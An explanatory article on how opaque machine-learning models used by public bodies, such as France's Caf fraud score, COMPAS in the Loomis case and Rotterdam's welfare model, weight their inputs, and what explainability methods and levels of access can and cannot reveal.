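# Black-box machine learning in public institutions: what explainability methods can and cannot reveal about how a model weights its inputs

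## Opaque models in public bodies and the question of how they weight inputs

Public bodies use machine-learning models to choose which benefit claims to check, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and to sort applications. A machine-learning model is a calculation that a computer has fitted to records of past cases, rather than a set of rules written out by officials. It takes recorded facts about a person, called *inputs* or *features*, such as age, income or months unemployed, and returns a number or a category. Some of these models are *opaque*, or *black boxes*, because their workings are secret or too complicated for even experts to follow by reading them.

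People who have to deal with an opaque model usually want to know how much a particular input counts. Some models store this as a single number, which anyone with the model file can look up. Other models have no such number, and the right answer depends on what the person asking means.

### From past cases to a score

France's family-benefit offices, the Caisses d'allocations familiales, pay 13.8 million households a month. Much of what they pay depends on what claimants declare about their income, work and family, so errors are common. Staff cannot examine every file closely, so they use a risk score to help choose which ones to check. Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes how the national fund built the version of the score in use since January 2026.

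Training starts from past cases with known answers. The fund used 12,000 randomly selected files that inspectors had checked, covering October 2021 to March 2023. If it had used files that inspectors already found suspicious, the model would have reflected the inspectors' habits as well as the claimants' errors.

Somebody must also decide what the model predicts, which is called its *target*. The fund chose overpayments of at least €600 lasting at least six months, which 18% of the sample had. This is a policy choice that excludes money owed *to* claimants, about a quarter of the money that checks correct. The fund's reason is that far more overpayments than underpayments remain uncorrected after two years (60% against 10%).

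The computer then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *parameters*, until the outputs match the known answers as closely as the chosen form of model allows. After that the parameters stay fixed, for several years in the French case, and scoring a new file takes only arithmetic. Scores are calculated monthly, according to the fund's ethics committee minutes, as Caf reports. A high score does not stop a payment, but it can lead to a visit from an inspector. In 2024 the previous model led to 166,000 checks, which were under 1% of all checks but 46% of those that inspectors made on site.

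### Readable and unreadable weights

A points table is the easiest kind of model to read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a five-line example that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. An algorithm selected the lines and their point values. The table adds one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24. It subtracts a point for release at 40 or over.

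A person with exactly two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 if released at 22, which the table converts to a risk of 73.1%. At 30 the score is 1 and the risk 50.0%, and at 45 the score is 0 and the risk 26.9%, so the effect of age is easy to see. Even here, though, an extra point doesn't always add the same amount of risk. Going from 1 to 2 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 3 to 4 adds only 7 (from 88.1% to 95.3%). Each extra point does always multiply the odds, the chance of arrest divided by the chance of no arrest, by about 2.7.

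The French model, a *logistic regression*, belongs to the same family. It multiplies each input by a stored number, its *coefficient*, adds the products and converts the sum to a probability. According to Caf, the fund chose this form because people can read it. The first of its two component models has 17 inputs. Other things equal, the risk rises if the household receives the minimum-income benefit or has a student child, and falls if a legal guardian manages the file. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital-rights group, points out in a court filing that the published programs contain the coefficients, which a reader can use to compute the factor by which each input multiplies the odds.

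The system is readable but not quite simple, because it combines two models. The second covers months after March 2025, when most offices began filling in claimants' income declarations for them, and the final score weights each model by the number of months it covers. For a file with a full two-year history, a score in January 2026 drew on the first model for 14 months and the second for 10. By December 2026, the split was 3 and 21. An input that appears in only one of the models therefore gains or loses weight over time, even though the coefficients don't change.

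A model built from *gradient-boosted trees* adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Suppose a benefit office had a model with two trees and a starting risk of 0.18. In the first tree, a recent change of income adds 0.20 for claimants under 30 and 0.05 for older ones, while a stable income subtracts 0.05 at any age. In the second, having children subtracts 0.10 for claimants under 30 and adds 0.02 for older ones, while having no children changes nothing.

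| Recent income change | Children | Score under 30 | Score at 30 or over | Difference from being under 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.38 | 0.23 | +0.15 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.28 | 0.25 | +0.03 |
| No | No | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.03 | 0.15 | −0.12 |

Being young raises one claimant's score, lowers another's and leaves a third's unchanged. If the four groups were the same size, the average difference would be +0.015, which doesn't match the difference for any group in the table. Real models of this type often have hundreds of trees and dozens of inputs, and nobody can draw up the full table for them.

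A neural network passes its inputs through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored parameters, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function to the total. Many units combine age with the other inputs, and later layers combine the outputs of those units again. No single parameter is therefore the weight of age, even though all the parameters are on file.

### Three causes of opacity

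Complexity of this sort is only one reason a person may be unable to see how a model works. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three such reasons, and *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) describes them along with possible remedies.

Some models are opaque because they are kept secret, either by a company protecting a product or by an agency that fears people will game the system once they know its rules. When La Quadrature du Net asked for the code of earlier versions of the French score, the fund first released a copy with nearly all the input names blacked out. The group eventually obtained two versions, with six inputs still hidden in one and three in the other. Meanwhile, a director of one of the offices had defended the algorithm as neutral because "no one can explain why a file is targeted". The fund had the formula all along, so it was responsible for at least some of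 that ignorance. Caf put the source code of the 2026 model online, the first time it had done so.

The next cause, lack of technical skill, limits what publication can achieve. Most people cannot read statistical code, so a claimant who downloads the French programs may still not understand them. Training and specialist journalists might help, as would plain documentation like that which the fund issued with its code.

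Burrell's remaining cause of opacity is complexity that even experts can't follow. The model combines so many inputs in so many ways that its arithmetic no longer matches the way people reason. Disclosure and education don't solve this problem. *What's happening inside the black box?* proposes only one remedy, which is to redesign the system.

Writers disagree about which cause of opacity is hardest to remove. *What's happening inside the black box?* treats secrecy as the easiest, since people created it and can undo it, at least where the law allows. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues nearly the opposite, that secrecy can be hard to overcome and is sometimes desirable, whereas explanation tools can address the other two causes. Much of the evidence on explanation tools bears on whether they can do so.

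When an agency says a model is too complex to explain, the real obstacle may be secrecy. Rudin notes that COMPAS, a commercial score widely used in American courts to estimate the chance of re-arrest, would probably be readable if its owner released it, judging by its documentation. Complexity is also partly a choice. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) stresses that whoever chooses the algorithm controls how opaque it is and may benefit from the opacity by escaping scrutiny, so outsiders should not take claims of complexity at face value.

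### Five types of system

Discussion of "AI in government" often runs very different systems together. A typology that public-administration researchers proposed in 2026 sorts them into five types.

| Type | Where its rules come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write them into software | Texas's TIERS platform for benefit eligibility |
| Glass-box | A computer derives them from data; experts can still inspect them | The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a Pennsylvania county's logistic regression for the risk of child abuse or neglect |
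| Black-box | A computer derives them from data; even experts cannot usefully inspect them | Amazon's abandoned system for screening job applicants |
| General-purpose | A developer trains one model on broad data for many uses | New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners |
| Agentic | A model pursues a goal over several steps and acts on other systems | The planned version of Bürokratt, Estonia's public-services assistant |

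The French score is a glass-box system, while a large set of boosted trees would be a black box. The difference is one of degree, since no one can fully understand a regression with thousands of inputs either. The typology is based on complexity, not secrecy, so a logistic regression that an agency refuses to publish is still a glass-box system, even though a claimant sees no more of it than of a neural network.

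The same researchers coded 91 highly cited papers on AI in public administration from 2019 to 2025. They could not tell which type of system 50 of the papers (55%) had studied. In 41%, they found at least one conclusion broader than the system under study could support. Readers should therefore check which type of system a general finding about the opacity of government AI came from before applying it to a particular benefit office.

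### The vocabulary of explanation

An *interpretable model* is simple enough that its own structure shows how each input affects the result. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Readers can see how the points table works from the table itself, but for a neural network they need a post-hoc explanation, which may be wrong.

Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation deals with one person's result, such as "Being under 30 added 0.15 to this claimant's score." A *global* explanation describes the model's behaviour over everyone, such as "Being under 30 adds 0.015 on average." Both statements are true of the two-tree model above.

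*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Rudin shows why an explanation can match a model's predictions without being faithful. For example, a model might predict re-arrest from age and criminal history alone. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions, but it would be false because the model has no race input.

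### Four meanings of "weight"

A claimant who asks "how does it weight my age?" could be asking for any of four things.

**The stored parameter.** In the points table, the parameter for age is +1 or −1. The two-tree model has no single number for age, which helps to select among several values in both trees. Even where a coefficient exists, its value depends on which other inputs the model includes. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) gives an example from another field. In a logistic regression on the work of AI coding agents, the coefficient for co-authorship was −1.09 in a smaller model and +1.44 once the model also included the agent, the task and other context. Both coefficients are accurate for their respective models, despite their opposite signs.

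**The effect of changing the age** is the difference in the model's output when the age changes and every other input stays the same. The last column of the table above shows this effect. Measuring it requires only the ability to run the model, and the result can differ from person to person.

The claimant with a score of 0.38 is 0.20 above the starting risk. The share of that 0.20 credited to each input, age or the change of income, is called its *attribution*. Because the two inputs act jointly, their shares depend on which case the claimant is compared with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) illustrates this with a score that is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input receives half the credit if both are 0 in the comparison case, but the second receives all of it if the first is 1 and the second is 0 in that case, and neither result is wrong. Shapley values, the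 best-known method of this kind, average an input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed, but they also require a case or group for comparison.

One way to measure how heavily a model weights an input such as age is to remove it, retrain the model and see how much worse it predicts. The loss may be tiny even if the original model used age for every claimant, because another input, such as the year of a first job, can stand in for it. *Which Site, and When* (2026) makes the general point that an input can be credited with predictions that did not need it. It is just as easy to give inputs too little credit. In a study that includes credit scoring, *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (2026) cautions that removing one of several correlated inputs can understate the importance of them all.

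These are different questions, not rival estimates of one quantity. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) take the same position in *Null importance* and warn against substituting methods that answer one question for methods that answer another. In one of their examples, an outcome occurs when exactly one of two coin flips comes up heads. Neither flip alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together determine it. An analyst who compared each input with the outcome separately would discard both.

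None of the four shows whether age *causes* overpayments, because that depends on claimants' lives and not on the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a well-known model of deaths from pneumonia that gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because doctors had treated those patients aggressively. A hospital that took the weight as medical advice would have withheld the care that had lowered their risk.

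### Who asks

An auditor mostly needs global answers and has to specify which kind. If the concern is that a model treats older people worse, one test is whether changing only a person's age changes their score, and another is whether scores differ between age groups. A model with no age input automatically passes the first test but can still fail the second because other inputs correlate with age.

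A caseworker reviewing a single file wants to know which facts in it deserve a second look, so a local attribution is more useful than any coefficient. Courts also face the question of whether the agency was entitled to use the input at all. In the French litigation, the public coefficients let the parties argue about the actual model, but La Quadrature du Net still objects to the inputs as discriminatory.

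The person affected may want to know what to change, or may want evidence. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) gives the example of someone who learns that a model discriminates by age and later uses this in legal proceedings. But those affected often do not know whether a model was involved. In October 2026 a British member of parliament asked how many benefit claims AI had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the Department for Work and Pensions does not use machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" means that the reply does not rule out a model that ranks or flags claims for an official, who then makes the referral.

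## Accurate data does not mean a known procedure

Accurate data can go into a formula that officials have never seen, or into one they have seen and should not be using. Officials who have to defend a score often say that its data are accurate. That may well be true, and may matter a great deal to the person concerned, but it does not resolve either problem.

### Six separate claims

An institution that stands behind a model may be making any of six claims, and each needs its own evidence.

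| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| This person's inputs are correct | A check of the file against payslips, court records or the person's own account |
| The training records are correct and representative | An audit of a sample of the records, and a comparison of the people in them with the people the model now scores |
| The model predicts well on unseen cases | A comparison of scores with later outcomes, for people who were not in the training records |
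| We hold the code and parameters | The files themselves, and a past score recalculated from them |
| We understand what they compute | Correct predictions of how the score will move when an input changes |
| The grounds are acceptable | Legal and ethical argument about each input and its use |

Each of these claims can be true even if the next is false. A claimant's file can be completely accurate even if the model was trained on records of a different sort of person. This would have happened if the French family-benefit fund had trained its model only on files that inspectors already found suspicious.

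Good records do not ensure good predictions either. Suppose an office has 1,000 accurate and representative past files and a program that memorises them. The program gives the right answer for all 1,000 but can only guess at the next one. Even a better program will predict poorly if claimants' errors depend mostly on things the files do not record.

An agency can show that a model predicts well by comparing its scores with later outcomes, even if the vendor keeps the code and formula secret. An agency that has the code may still not understand the model, as the example of several hundred boosted trees showed. People can also understand a model and still object to its inputs, as in the French litigation.

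### What Eric Loomis could check

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the defendant could check the facts behind his risk score but not the formula. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His pre-sentence report, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered in the case, included an assessment from COMPAS, the commercial risk score mentioned earlier.

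COMPAS takes its inputs from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. It scores three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, designed it to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders, and Wisconsin's department chose it as its statewide tool in 2012. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The sentencing judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk scores. Loomis received two consecutive sentences totaling six years of confinement and five of supervision.

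Loomis argued that due process entitled him to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not verify the score without knowing how COMPAS weighed its factors. He had a list of 21 questions with the answers recorded for him, including 12 arrests, at least five returns to custody while on parole, and four new charges or arrests while on probation. He could compare these answers with public records, but Northpointe treated the rest, including how the factors were weighed, as a trade secret.

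The court pointed out that the company's guide for practitioners gave some idea of the method. According to the guide, the scores depend largely on criminal history, with limited use of matters such as substance abuse and criminal associates. Many formulas fit that description. One might give a point for every arrest, while another might ignore arrests and give three points for every return to custody. Both rely on criminal history but would rank defendants differently.

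The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it counted gender as a risk factor. The state replied that men and women got the same assessment, and that COMPAS then compared each person with others of the same gender. These methods could push scores in opposite directions. If gender is a risk factor, a man scores higher than a woman with the same history, because men reoffend more on average. If COMPAS ranks people within their own gender, and women's raw scores tend to be lower, the woman may score higher, because her history is more unusual among women. The court upheld the use of gender without settling which account was right, reasoning that it makes the scores more accurate.

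The court accepted that the scores do not show how COMPAS uses the information, but held that a judge may still consider them, within limits. It reasoned that Loomis had been able to verify the answers, had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, and could point to other information that cast doubt on the scores.

Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may a score be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge has to give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS assessment must also carry written warnings on the following points:

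- The company's claim to trade secrecy has prevented disclosure of how COMPAS weighs factors and determines scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population.
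- Northpointe developed it for corrections departments and not for sentencing.

The court expected these warnings to help judges decide how much weight a score deserves. They may make judges more cautious in general, but they help little with a particular defendant, because a judge who doesn't know the formula cannot tell whether a high score reflects something important or something trivial in that person's history.

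Evidence that COMPAS was accurate would not have shown how it weighted its inputs. A study in Wisconsin could have shown how often the scores were right there, but not how many points COMPAS gave for 12 arrests. The existing evidence of accuracy was also mixed. A New York study put the accuracy of the reoffending scale at 71%. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners, while a 2010 study found that the general scale met the conventional standard and the violence scale did not.

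Loomis lost partly because the sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The case therefore did not test what should happen when an unexplained score changes a sentence. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's request to file a brief, which Abrahamson thought was a mistake. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, so the Wisconsin ruling stands.

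### One wrong answer in a parole file

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, was denied parole in 2016 because of a high COMPAS score, according to a 2017 account reproduced in the AI Incident Database. He had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. Rodríguez found an error in one of the inputs, but the score had not been corrected when he went back to the parole board the following year. He could not show how the error had affected the score because the company behind COMPAS kept the weights secret. He did win parole in 2017.

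A wrong input is often the most straightforward ground for an appeal, but the person also has to show that the error mattered. Suppose a score is a simple total of points and Rodríguez had 8. Correcting a one-point error would leave him at 7, and the board might not change its view. Correcting a five-point error would lower his score to 3, and he would look like a much lower risk.

He didn't need the whole formula to find out how much the error had raised his score. Someone with access to the software could have corrected that one answer, run it again, and measured the drop, without the company having to publish anything. This test would not have resolved Loomis's complaint about the formula, because running COMPAS again with the same answers would have produced the same scores.

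### Two models that fit the same records

Weights can also be uncertain even when every record is right and nobody is hiding anything. Suppose a benefit office records whether each claimant has sent in a form late and whether they have moved house, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. In its training records, every claimant has done either both or neither, perhaps because people who move miss the letter with the form.

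Model A scores 20 × late. Model B scores 10 × late + 10 × moves.

| Late form | Moved house | In the training records? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 20 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 0 | 10 |

The models agree on every past case. Then a new claimant, who was late with a form but has not moved, scores 20 under A and 10 under B. If the office investigates anyone who scores 15 or more, it will investigate this claimant only if it uses A.

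Any model that gives *w* points for a late form and 20 − *w* for a move also fits the records perfectly. If *w* is 30, the score is 30 × late − 10 × moves, and moving house counts in a claimant's favour. The records fix the sum of the two weights at 20 but don't determine how it is divided between them. The new claimant's score is *w*, so any score is compatible with the data.

If the unseen cases come from the same source, the usual test on them will not show whether the model relies on late forms or on moves, because the two will coincide in those cases too. The office would have to find claimants who had submitted a form late but not moved, or who had moved but submitted their forms on time.

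In practice, the choice between Models A and B depends on how the software works and doesn't reflect a discovery about claimants. Many regression programs discourage large weights by adding a penalty based on their squares. Model A's penalty is 20² = 400 and Model B's is 10² + 10² = 200, so such a program would tend to produce B. A decision tree needs only one of the inputs to separate the two groups in the records, so it would produce A or a version of A that uses only moves.

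*Model multiplicity* is the existence of several models that predict about equally well but weight inputs differently. Real inputs seldom coincide perfectly, but strongly correlated inputs create much the same problem, with small differences in accuracy between the models. A possible example is a 2014 study, mentioned in Abrahamson's opinion in the Loomis case, in which a model with only four inputs (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS. When two models perform equally well, researchers cannot tell from accuracy which set of weights is in use. This is one of the difficulties for those who have tried to reconstruct COMPAS from outside. Multiplicity also gives some reason to expect that an accurate simple model exists.

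An office that holds the file for Model A knows that a late form counts for 20 points, but it cannot say that its data required that number. If the claimant asks why the office did not use Model B, it cannot answer by pointing to the accuracy of its records.

### Correct records and a dangerous weight

In the late-form example, the records do not determine the weights. In the pneumonia example described earlier, the records clearly supported a weight, but acting on it would have been dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the case.

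In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the best network gave the one who died the higher risk about 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a logistic regression. But a different method, which produced readable rules from the same data, revealed the misleading link between asthma and a lower risk.

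The records were correct. Fewer of these patients did die, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A test on unseen patients would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same treatment. The pattern even improved the predictions, and would have caused harm only if a hospital used the score to decide whom to send home.

The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but they were more worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later fitted pneumonia data with a readable model that shows the effect of each input as a separate graph. It predicted about as well as the best opaque models. In this model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, as asthma had. Doctors could spot these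 effects in the graphs and correct them before anyone relied on the score.

### Data, rules or weights in South Africa

When a court rules against an automated system, the fault may lie in the data, in the rules that people wrote or in weights learned from past cases. Litigation over South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant involves the data and the written rules, although commentators often discuss it as a case about AI. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who cannot support themselves. It pays R370 a month to about 8 million people (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

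The social security agency checks whether applicants are poor enough by looking them up in government databases and asking their banks how much money they received that month. It refuses anyone who received more than R624. Two campaigning organisations challenged the system, and in *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the North Gauteng High Court found much of it unconstitutional.

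Some of the faults were in the data. Both sides accepted that the databases, which cover matters such as tax, student aid and unemployment insurance, were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly. People stayed on them after their circumstances had changed. The campaigners cited a 2021 report that found the unemployment data were one to two years old and suggested that the system was wrongly rejecting about 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million.

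The bank check had a different fault, which was in its rule for counting income. Suppose an unemployed applicant receives R700 from a cousin, once, to help pay for a funeral. The bank reports the deposit correctly, but the agency counts all incoming money as income, so the applicant is over the limit. The court held that "income" means money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. Under that definition, the applicant has no income. Better bank records would not have prevented the mistake. *Where social and economic justice meet*, from the Oxford Human Rights Hub, also lists the broad reading of "income" and the outdated databases as separate reasons why people lost the grant.

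The court also objected to the R624 limit. It had matched the official food poverty line when the government agreed to it, but by 2023 the line had risen to R760. Everybody knew the limit and how the agency applied it, so the dispute was only about whether the limit was acceptable.

The judgment describes no learned weights. The closest equivalent was the order of priority between the two checks, which officials had chosen themselves. When the bank and the databases gave different answers, the bank's answer prevailed, so the databases had no weight in those cases. The court saw no good reason for this order, since both checks wrongly excluded people.

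This is a hand-coded system in the typology from the previous section, but legal scholar Mark Gaffley draws lessons from it for AI in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The advice to monitor automated decisions applies to both kinds of system, but the case does not show how machine-learning models weigh their inputs. Gaffley also blames the online process for a sharp fall in successful applicants. According to the judgment, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. But the new regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the figures do not show how much of the fall was due to automation.

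The Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of a person's means and a necessary protection against fraud in such a large scheme. It also warned that a narrower definition of income could raise the cost by up to R60 billion a year. The High Court agreed that safeguards were necessary, but held that the state could not save money by using checks that excluded eligible people.

The government appealed. Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026) explains that the Global Center on AI Governance, where Gaffley is a director, joined as a friend of the court to argue that automation without safeguards can discriminate against poor people. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that by then the government put the cost of expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered at up to R139 billion a year. The Supreme Court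 of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. Damons reported on 25 November that it had still not ruled. If it accepts the government's definition of income, the applicant with the R700 deposit will be ineligible after all, even though the bank record is the same.

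## What can be learned at each level of access to a model

Anyone who wants to know how a public body's model weights its inputs is limited to what that body has released. A claimant may have only a score, while an auditor may have the model and the records behind it.

| Access to | What it can establish about weighting | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One's own score | The total effect of all the inputs | Which inputs mattered, and in which direction |
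| A list of inputs | That the model makes no direct use of a fact missing from the list | How much each listed input counts, if at all |
| Test cases | How the score moves when chosen inputs change | What happens in cases nobody has tried |
| The model file | The exact calculation, for any case | Whether a given combination of inputs occurs in real life, and why the model treats it as it does |
| The training data | Which people the model learned from, and which inputs go together | Whether the scores are right for today's claimants |
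| Later outcomes | Whether scores are equally accurate for different groups | Whether an input causes the outcome, and whether the agency should use it |

Access does not always come in this order. Journalists have examined one important model without knowing the outcomes, and have studied another using data on outcomes but without access to the model.

### Scores, input lists and test cases

A claimant who sees only their total score cannot tell how much each fact added to it. If someone with a late form and a recent move scores 6, many different splits between the two facts would produce that total, as with the two models that fitted the same records. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes the same difficulty for someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 but cannot verify it or test alternatives.

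A list of inputs would at least show what the model could have used, but agencies often withhold even that. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American nonprofit, has made many records requests about Fraudcaster, a commercial system for detecting benefit fraud. When Feathers described these efforts in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, the center still did not know all the system's inputs. Some agencies released contracts that required the vendor to run validation tests, then resisted releasing the results, saying they were proprietary or confidential.

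Someone who can submit test cases can measure an input's effect without seeing the model. Glenn Rodríguez could have done this by having his corrected COMPAS answers run again. If the claimant's score dropped from 6 to 3 without the move, the move added 3 points in that file. It might have a different effect in another file, as age did in the two-tree model, and nobody can try every file, since even 20 yes-or-no inputs allow more than a million combinations.

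Stewart proposes giving people a right to run such tests on decisions that affect them, and supports the idea with a survey of 168 legal cases about algorithms. Among the cases that had ended, people with some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those with none won 1 of 11. Stewart cautions that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. The coding may also have widened the gap, because in borderline cases Stewart counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. Some of what the survey records as access may therefore be the strength of the case.

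### What Rotterdam released

Between 2017 and 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for breaking the benefit rules, deliberately or not. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* explains how a team of investigative journalists analyzed the model.

The model uses gradient-boosted trees, like the two-tree example, and gives each person a score between 0 and 1. Its 315 inputs include age, neighbourhood, the length of a person's last relationship and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It has 500 trees, each with up to nine questions such as "Is your gender female?" Nobody could work out the effect of an input by reading as many as 4,500 questions.

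The journalists made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Rotterdam was the only city willing to share its code. It first released the model's training code, a list of inputs ranked by importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. It released more documents over the course of a year. The city agreed to hand over the model file in autumn 2022, when it faced possible court action.

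Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. The web file with the charts also contained the real records, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that this was a mistake and asked the journalists to delete the data. They kept it for the analysis and planned to delete it after publication. They never received the labels, which record whether investigators found that each person had broken the rules.

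Each release let the journalists learn something they could not learn from the earlier ones. The ranking listed age first, at nearly three times the importance of the next input, but a ranking of this kind does not show whether an input raises or lowers the score. The journalists needed the model file to establish that being young raised it. The training data, released later, contained little evidence about young people. Only 52 people in it were under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880.

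The training code included a script to check whether the model picked out too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script.

### Scoring every person twice

To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data. They set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, changed nothing else, and ran both copies through the model. Any difference between a person's two scores had to come from the gender input.

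They then counted how many people in each copy scored above a cut-off, set so that 10% of the original training data exceeded it. They repeated the test for other traits and combinations of traits.

| Profiles compared | How many times as likely to score above the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Female and male | 1.25 |
| Poor Dutch and strong Dutch | 2.22 |
| Mother with financial difficulties and man with the opposite traits | Almost 3 |
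| Migrant mother and single Dutch man | More than 5 |

Scoring above the cut-off did not always lead to an investigation. The top 10% of 30,000 people is 3,000, but the city typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 a year.

A simple comparison of men's and women's scores would have understated the effect of gender. Women's real scores were only 0.01 higher on average, but changing gender alone produced a difference of almost 0.02. Other differences in the files, perhaps better Dutch among women, partly offset the effect. For parenthood, a simple comparison would have overstated the effect. Parents were about 1.7 times as likely as the average person in the data to score above the cut-off, but changing everyone's file to show one child raised the share of people above the cut-off by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap came from other things parents tend to have in common, such as having been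 in a relationship.

This model has around 20 inputs about language, so language has no single weight. The figure of 2.22 comes from changing several of these inputs together. One input stores the language a person speaks as a number, and many people had the code 0. People with this code were over-represented among the high scores, but the city admitted that it did not know what the code meant, and having the model file does not reveal its meaning.

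The journalists built the combined profiles partly from traits that had already raised scores in the single tests, so "more than 5" describes an extreme comparison and not the average migrant mother. The share of people above the cut-off depends heavily on where the cut-off is set. When everyone in the training data was given the migrant mother's traits, just over 26% exceeded the original cut-off, and nearly 50% exceeded a lower one that the journalists estimated for the city's actual welfare population.

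Lighthouse Reports states several other limits:

- Without the labels, the journalists could not tell whether the model was less accurate for some groups than for others, or whether groups with higher scores broke the rules more often. They had only the city's overall evaluation, which found the model 50% more accurate than choosing people at random.
- The training data did not represent the city's welfare recipients. About half the people in it had broken the rules, compared with about 21% in a random sample. Some had entered the data because of anonymous tips, or because the city was investigating a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood.
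- Changing one trait can create an unlikely person, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The journalists found more than 130 dependencies between inputs and changed linked ones together, but this did not remove every odd combination.
- Rotterdam retrained the model every year, so the results apply to the version used in 2020 and 2021. About 70% of its inputs matched those of the 2017–2018 version.

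The journalists also ran the tests on artificial records that resembled the training data, and mostly got similar results. The missing labels matter a great deal for judging whether the model was fair, since a model meant to find risk will give some groups higher scores than others. They matter much less for working out how it weighted its inputs. The file shows that, on average across these records, being female in itself raised the score. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions.

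### Explanation methods on the same model

Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology later asked whether post-hoc explanations would have made the system safer, in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*. They introduce it only as a model from "a major Dutch city", but it is the same system, since they name Rotterdam in the body of the paper and use the files that Lighthouse Reports published.

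They worked from public documents, because the city declined an interview, and used a method from safety engineering that looks for ways in which the controls on a system can fail. They identified five hazards:

- The data were poor or biased.
- Officials could not understand the scores well enough to challenge them.
- The city did not tell people that a model had selected them.
- Complaints were hard to make and came too late.
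- The model could keep selecting people whom investigators had already cleared.

Buszydlik and colleagues concluded that even perfect explanations could reasonably mitigate only two of the five. Explanations might help officials question a score and might help a claimant complain or change something. They could not make the city disclose that it was using a model, or establish whether an input such as a caseworker's opinion was a proper ground for suspicion.

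The researchers also generated counterfactual explanations, which state a change in the inputs that would have changed the result, and found that some required changes to as many as 70 inputs, too many for any claimant to act on. Officials could instead examine how inputs work together, but 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs, so they could look at only a small fraction of them. Buszydlik and colleagues doubt that a simpler type of model would have helped much, because most people could not follow even a logistic regression with 315 inputs.

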